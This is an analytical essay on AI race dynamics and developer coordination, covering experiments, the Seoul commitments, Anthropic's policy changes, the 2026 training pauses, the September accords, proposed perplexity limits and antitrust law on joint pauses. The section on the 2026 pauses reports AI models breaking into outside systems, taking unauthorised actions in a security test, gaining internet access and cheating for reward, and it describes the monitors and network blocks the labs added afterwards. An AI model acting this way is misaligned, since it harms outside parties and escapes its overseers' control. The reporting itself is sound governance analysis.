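People in an experiment responded to each other's risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a repeated race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

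Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round. Players also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

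This is modest evidence for the pressure in the race model, since the researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the careful developers too. One hopeful sign was that players who had made an unsafe choice were more likely to switch back when their opponent had chosen safely.

Governments may add to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Investors also have a lot at stake, because roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. A company that paused while a competitor released better models would have to explain the pause to its shareholders every quarter.

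### What published reviews would give away

Pledge-and-review depends on publishing what each party does, but in the race model, sharing information can make disaster more likely. With two hostile teams, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 42 per cent when both teams know both. A national report that revealed how close a rival's unreleased model was could therefore lead a developer to drop precautions.

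In practice, published reviews would probably do less harm than those numbers suggest. Developers already know a good deal about their own models, and they can often use public tests to compare them with their rivals' released models. The better comparison is therefore between the last two columns of the table. With two hostile teams, publicity raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent, but with five it raises the risk by less than one percentage point.

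Publicity can also calm a race when people overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, although the United States was ahead. Better information would have weakened the case for a rushed build-up. In the race model, too, a leader that discovers it has a large lead can be more careful.

The dangerous information in the model is about capability. A public national report could describe a developer's tests, incidents and safeguards, while only a small group of inspectors would see information about the capabilities of unreleased models. Separating the two would be difficult, because the results of dangerous-capability tests also reveal capability. But complete secrecy would be worse for an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.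 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

### What developers think a pause would achieve

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade them to stop.

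He did think a slight slowdown was possible if export controls first gave the democracies a few years' lead. In the delay formula, he wanted to raise L and r by force because he did not expect an agreement. His argument is fairly convincing about one company stopping alone, since several others are close behind. It is weaker for the democracies as a group, because it assumes that authoritarian countries could keep up the pace without them.

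In February, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors continued (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). That is too strong if the developers' accidents are even partly independent, because a company that stops training can't cause an accident with its next model. But if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, it might remove less risk by stopping than an average developer would.

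By June Anthropic was more open to a pause. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society, wrote that one developer could pause immediately but that this "accomplishes much less". It would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation they think the world needs. They also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

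Favaro and Clark think a joint pause could work if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions and each could verify that the others had stopped. The participants would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark admit that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Governments have verified arms treaties before, but they needed decades to build the trust and equipment, and Favaro and Clark doubt there will be that much time for AI.

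They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer that really would rather pause than race, as long as everyone else pauses, is not in a prisoner's dilemma and mainly needs to know what the others are doing. A developer that would rather continue alone must also face a penalty, such as losing its supply of chips. But Anthropic's promise is easy to make while no one can yet verify a pause, and Nolan notes that the company had filed to go public only a week earlier. Some observers suspected that it was advertising the power of its own models.

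More than 1,200 employees of leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories, along with the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

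The petition's signatories wrote that every company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei wrote something similar in January, but he concluded that stopping was untenable, whereas the signatories treat the lack of coordination as a problem that governments can work on. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks the work could begin with just the United States and China, without a global mechanism. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the petition's wording is too soft. He doubts that security measures and oversight would help much once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, and would prefer that nobody build such systems.

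The petition is good evidence that many people at the leading developers would accept a coordinated slowdown, or at least want the option, but much weaker evidence about potential defectors. According to a tally quoted by thezvi, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, but only 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. He remarked on the absence of xAI, now part of SpaceX, and none of the prominent signatories he lists works for a Chinese developer.

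## Whether a handful of developers keep voluntary promises

If only about ten developers matter, they might be able to restrain themselves without a treaty. Many of them already write their own safety pledges and report on them, much as states do under the Paris Agreement. Economists have tested this method in laboratory groups of about the same size, and the developers' own record goes back to 2024.

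### Pledge-and-review among five players

Scott Barrett, whose model of self-enforcing treaties favours small groups, later tested pledge-and-review in an experiment with Dannenberg, reported in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016). They had 195 students at a German university play a game in groups of five. Each student received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip earned every member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Every chip beyond the fiftieth lowered the chance of that loss, which reached zero only if the group contributed all 100.

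Each chip beyond the fiftieth cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player on top of the usual €0.05. The group therefore gains €2.25 from a red chip, but the player who contributes it gives up €1 and gets back only €0.45.

Each group first chose a common target. The players then announced non-binding pledges and contributed in two stages. Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the group, they did so after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. A bad grade carried no penalty, though it may have embarrassed the player.

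Review mostly changed what players said they would do. When grading followed the pledges or came at the end, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher and also pledged more. Grading had no direct effect on contributions. Groups that expected grades at the end contributed 19 per cent more than groups without review, which lowered their average risk of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent. But this difference was only borderline statistically significant, and grading at the other two times made no significant difference. In all four versions, players pledged less than the target required and contributed less than they had pledged.

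Players could learn more from a low pledge than from a high one. Those who pledged little almost always gave little, but so did some who pledged a lot. Melnick's model of voters and leaders predicts much the same, because a leader who doesn't intend to act can still make the same ambitious promise as one who does.

Reluctant players also discouraged the rest. Barrett and Dannenberg counted anyone who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage as a free rider. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had one free rider in total, while the 6 groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.7 each. This is partly arithmetic, because a group with a free rider starts well short of its target. But willing contributors also gave less in the second stage once they saw somebody hold back.

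Barrett and Dannenberg found no evidence that the procedure does harm. They would keep it but add measures that give free riders a reason to change, such as trade arrangements.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In an earlier experiment, players kept their promises almost perfectly when they knew exactly how much their group had to contribute to avoid a loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each group had 200 chips, half of them cheap and half expensive. In the simplest version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. In other versions, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were.

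| What the players knew | Average contribution, out of 200 chips | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The threshold only | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss only | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

A known threshold removes most of the temptation to cheat. If nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can bring the total to the required 150 by also giving 15, which costs €6 and avoids a loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more expensive chip costs the player €1 and lowers the risk of that loss by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth about €0.15 to the player, in addition to the usual €0.05 return.

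When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one player gave much less than promised. When the threshold was unknown, players proposed higher group targets but gave about half as much, and at least three-quarters of them broke their pledges.

Frontier AI resembles the versions of the experiment with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows at what capability a model could escape its developer's control, so no single training run looks like the one that will cause a disaster. The experiment suggests that better evidence about where the danger begins would help cooperation more than better evidence about how bad it would be. However, every player knew the loss was real, while some people who make decisions about AI doubt there is a serious danger.

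### What the experiments can show about AI

An experiment can isolate the effect of review by holding everything else constant, which nobody can do for the Paris Agreement. The experiment's group size also suits frontier AI better than climate, since five or ten players is about right for frontier AI. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that stabilising the climate will take more than five countries and that free riding generally gets worse in larger groups.

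Most of the other differences suggest that promises are easier to keep in the laboratory than in the AI industry. The students had equal resources, and after each stage they saw exactly what everyone had contributed. A developer cannot easily see what its rivals train in private. In the game, a player who kept a chip gained only the chip, but a developer that carries on while others stop can also take their customers. Students in the 2016 game could earn at most €38.50 and could not lose their own money, whereas a frontier developer risks billions and answers to shareholders.

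On the other hand, the students played the real game only once, with people they might never meet again. The heads of AI companies deal with each other for years, in front of journalists, regulators and their own staff, so a broken promise may hurt them more than a bad grade hurt a student. The experiments are therefore a better guide to how cooperation breaks down than to how often it would break down among developers.

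### The Seoul commitments

The closest thing to pledge-and-review among developers began at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments there, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company planned to stay below them.

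The strongest promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) was that, in the extreme, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Each company sets these thresholds itself, with advice from its home government and others. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. IBM and Samsung published something narrower. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

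Twelve of the twenty signatories produced a framework, including all the leading American developers. The important gap is in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, produced one. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they have broken no promise, but one of them may still have the weakest safeguards.

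Publishing a framework is also much easier than following one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The Paris Agreement at least has common rules for what a national report must contain.

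Where outsiders could check earlier promises, companies had kept some much better than others. A study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, and worst on protecting their models' weights. Watermarking is comparatively cheap, while protecting weights from a determined government's hackers is very expensive. Similarly, more than a third of the students with an unknown threshold gave exactly their ten cheap chips and no expensive ones.

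### The retreat from pausing alone

Anthropic had made one of the most demanding pledges. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

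Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, which had been Anthropic's firmest limit on its own conduct. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits the company to more reporting, through regular risk reports with provisions for external review. It also contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

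Anthropic argued that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026) adds in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company once hoped for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

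Anthropic has a point, because one company's pause delays dangerous capabilities very little when rivals are close behind. But most of this was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic sacrificed little under the promise as long as its safeguards kept up with its models, and it withdrew the promise before it had to give up an important model for long.

Anthropic at least made the change openly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, Zvi complains that Anthropic has largely given up on hard commitments, but prefers an official withdrawal to a quiet breach later. Anthropic also published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires, so it arguably followed the procedure while dropping much of the substance. The Paris Agreement expects each new national pledge to go further than the last, but no similar expectation applies to a company's policy. Anthropic had revised its policy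 four more times by 8 July.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause alone if they approached their own danger thresholds. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. For the index, seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, who proposed certifying whole jurisdictions, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

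Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight developers. Four of the nine companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. These are good reasons not to rely heavily on the grades. But the finding that companies withdrew promises depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare an old policy with a new one.

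A weakness of promises that depend on rivals is that developers can all keep them without pausing. Suppose that Anthropic promises to pause if OpenAI does, and OpenAI promises to pause if Anthropic does. Both would keep their word if they both paused, but also if neither did.

### The training pauses of 2026

Two developers paused some of their training in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one incident, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

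Both companies partly blamed reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The model may learn to earn the reward by cheating or by breaking into another system. OpenAI added a monitor that alerts staff within 30 minutes and triggers an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the problem in that time. Anthropic blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and had moved about 150 engineers from products to security since April.

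OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, the company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | Two weeks |
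| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |

These pauses are evidence that a developer can stop while its rivals continue. Anthropic stopped for its own reasons, though, not to match OpenAI. Nolan describes Anthropic as only the second leading laboratory to disclose such a pause, so by early September no other large developer had publicly followed.

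The pauses also required fairly little sacrifice. OpenAI's two stoppages lasted about 25 days in total, just over a quarter of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in December. The August pause covered only part of the company's training. Each company was fixing a problem that threatened its own business, since another break-in could bring lawsuits or scare off investors. A developer that stops to repair its own systems might not stop for a danger that mostly threatens other people.

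Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to the July staff letter. The letter may have made the decisions easier, but both companies had just seen their agents attack outsiders, and that alone probably explains the pauses.

Scientists have managed a joint voluntary pause before. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers held off until scientists agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference at Asilomar in California. But most of those researchers depended on public grants, and few had a product to sell. AI developers have paying customers and competitors, so they would lose much more by pausing.

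### The promises of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, four American laboratories backed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei published his plan in the morning. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed soon after. In the evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, and finds no comparable shift in position in China.

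The four executives endorsed a slower pace but set no rate, starting date or test, so their endorsement is not much of a pledge. The most specific commitment that day was about access. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with offices, badges and laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. Neither company made this depend on what its rivals did. The promise is more useful than the general statements around it because outsiders with that kind of access could also tell whether a later pause was real.

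David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they really wanted either to get rules that favoured them or to influence the election.

The White House accord of 29 September has a wider membership but does not ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, the text makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company is to:

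- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons
- give an internal team the job of making sure these controls work
- hire an independent outside auditor
- set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would oversee it. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he announced no means of enforcement. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and its text suggests that governments might later turn the steps into law.

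An outside auditor is still better than a company grading itself. But a board committee evaluates the results, and its members answer to the company's owners. Unless the companies also publish their reports, none of them can tell whether its rivals are keeping their promises. Even in the 2016 experiment, where players saw every contribution, review had only a small effect on what they gave.

### The capability limits proposed in November

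OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

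OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggests perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to each word or part of a word that might come next. If it gives the correct ones an average probability of 1 in 8 (strictly, a geometric average), its perplexity is 8. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum that no model may go below without approval. Calculating perplexity takes little compute, but developers would need to use the same hidden texts and adjust for differences in how their models divide words.

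Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to predict text can become much better at programming or hacking through later practice, with little change in its perplexity. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore comply and still make its model far more capable. It would also rely more on reinforcement learning, which both companies partly blamed for the summer's incidents.

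An agreed perplexity limit would make a breach easier to identify, but it would not by itself recreate the version of the 2012 game in which players cooperated. The students in that version kept their pledges because falling short of 150 chips cost every one of them €15, including any player who cheated. Passing the perplexity limit would cause no loss unless the real danger happened to begin there. The laboratories would have to create a penalty themselves, and nobody has yet agreed to one.

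### Who has promised what

The pledges overlap most among American developers. The table covers the leading laboratories and some of their closest followers. It leaves out the November limits because they are still a proposal.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Slower pace, 12 September 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, published a framework | Endorsed | Signed |
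| OpenAI | Signed, published a framework | Endorsed | Signed |
| Google | Signed, published a framework | Endorsed | Signed |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed, published a framework | Endorsed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed, published a framework | Not among the four | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed, published a framework | Not among the four | Did not sign |
| Z.ai | Signed, published no framework | Not among the four | Did not sign |
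| Moonshot AI | Did not sign | Not among the four | Did not sign |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Not among the four | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Not among the four | Did not sign |

Only the Seoul commitments ever included a Chinese frontier developer, and that developer broke its promise. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The institute's reviewers thought the three companies' scores largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiatives, and criticised them for leaving the most serious risks to the government. If they are right, an appeal to Chinese companies would achieve less than an agreement with Beijing.

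Chinese developers were never likely to join an accord signed at the White House. By Amodei's reasoning, any slowdown under the accord could therefore last no longer than the American lead over China.

### When competitors may agree to slow down

American developers also have a legal reason to be careful about making promises to one another. Nolan reports that Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing AI together. Such a mechanism may be hard to make lawful, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains how it might apply to a joint pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

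Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements as illegal per se, whatever the companies' justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall in this group. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, a court will not ask whether they had good reasons. A pact among AI developers to stop training and releasing models has much the same form.

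Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise.

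Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider how much it could cost to test that in court. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, customers can bring class actions, and a state attorney general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

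The risk depends on how a pause works. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme.

| How the pause works | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
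|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals may carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Developers sign a formal agreement to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se | A court may strike it down |
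| A law orders every developer to stop at a set threshold | Little or none | Congress has to pass it |

For a joint pause to work, developers need firm commitments, notices to one another, inspections and penalties, so that they can trust that nobody is cheating. These features also make the pause easier to prosecute, because they would help to prove in court that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were.

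Developers can therefore do a good deal lawfully as long as each acts alone. Altman was right that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to begin work on safety. A company can invite evaluators in, publish its test results or pause its own training. The White House accord is probably safe under antitrust law too, since each company promises to control its own models and none promises to produce less. The limits OpenAI proposed in November would be much riskier if the laboratories signed them as a contract, because the laboratories would then be agreeing on which models nobody may build.

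A president's approval would not make such a contract lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials knew about their programme and had encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that only Congress could grant immunity, and only through the procedure Congress had laid down. An agreement that included Chinese or European developers could also come under Chinese or EU competition law.

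The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, could reduce the uncertainty with new guidelines. They have opened a public inquiry into how competitors may work together, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants them to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But guidelines would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so a cautious company might still refuse to sign.

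A statute would be the surest solution, because if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, the companies would be obeying the law instead of conspiring to restrict output. Felstead does not want a general antitrust exemption, which dominant companies could use to hide ordinary collusion. But Congress is deadlocked on AI, and Trump opposes federal legislation on it, so American developers cannot count on such a statute soon.
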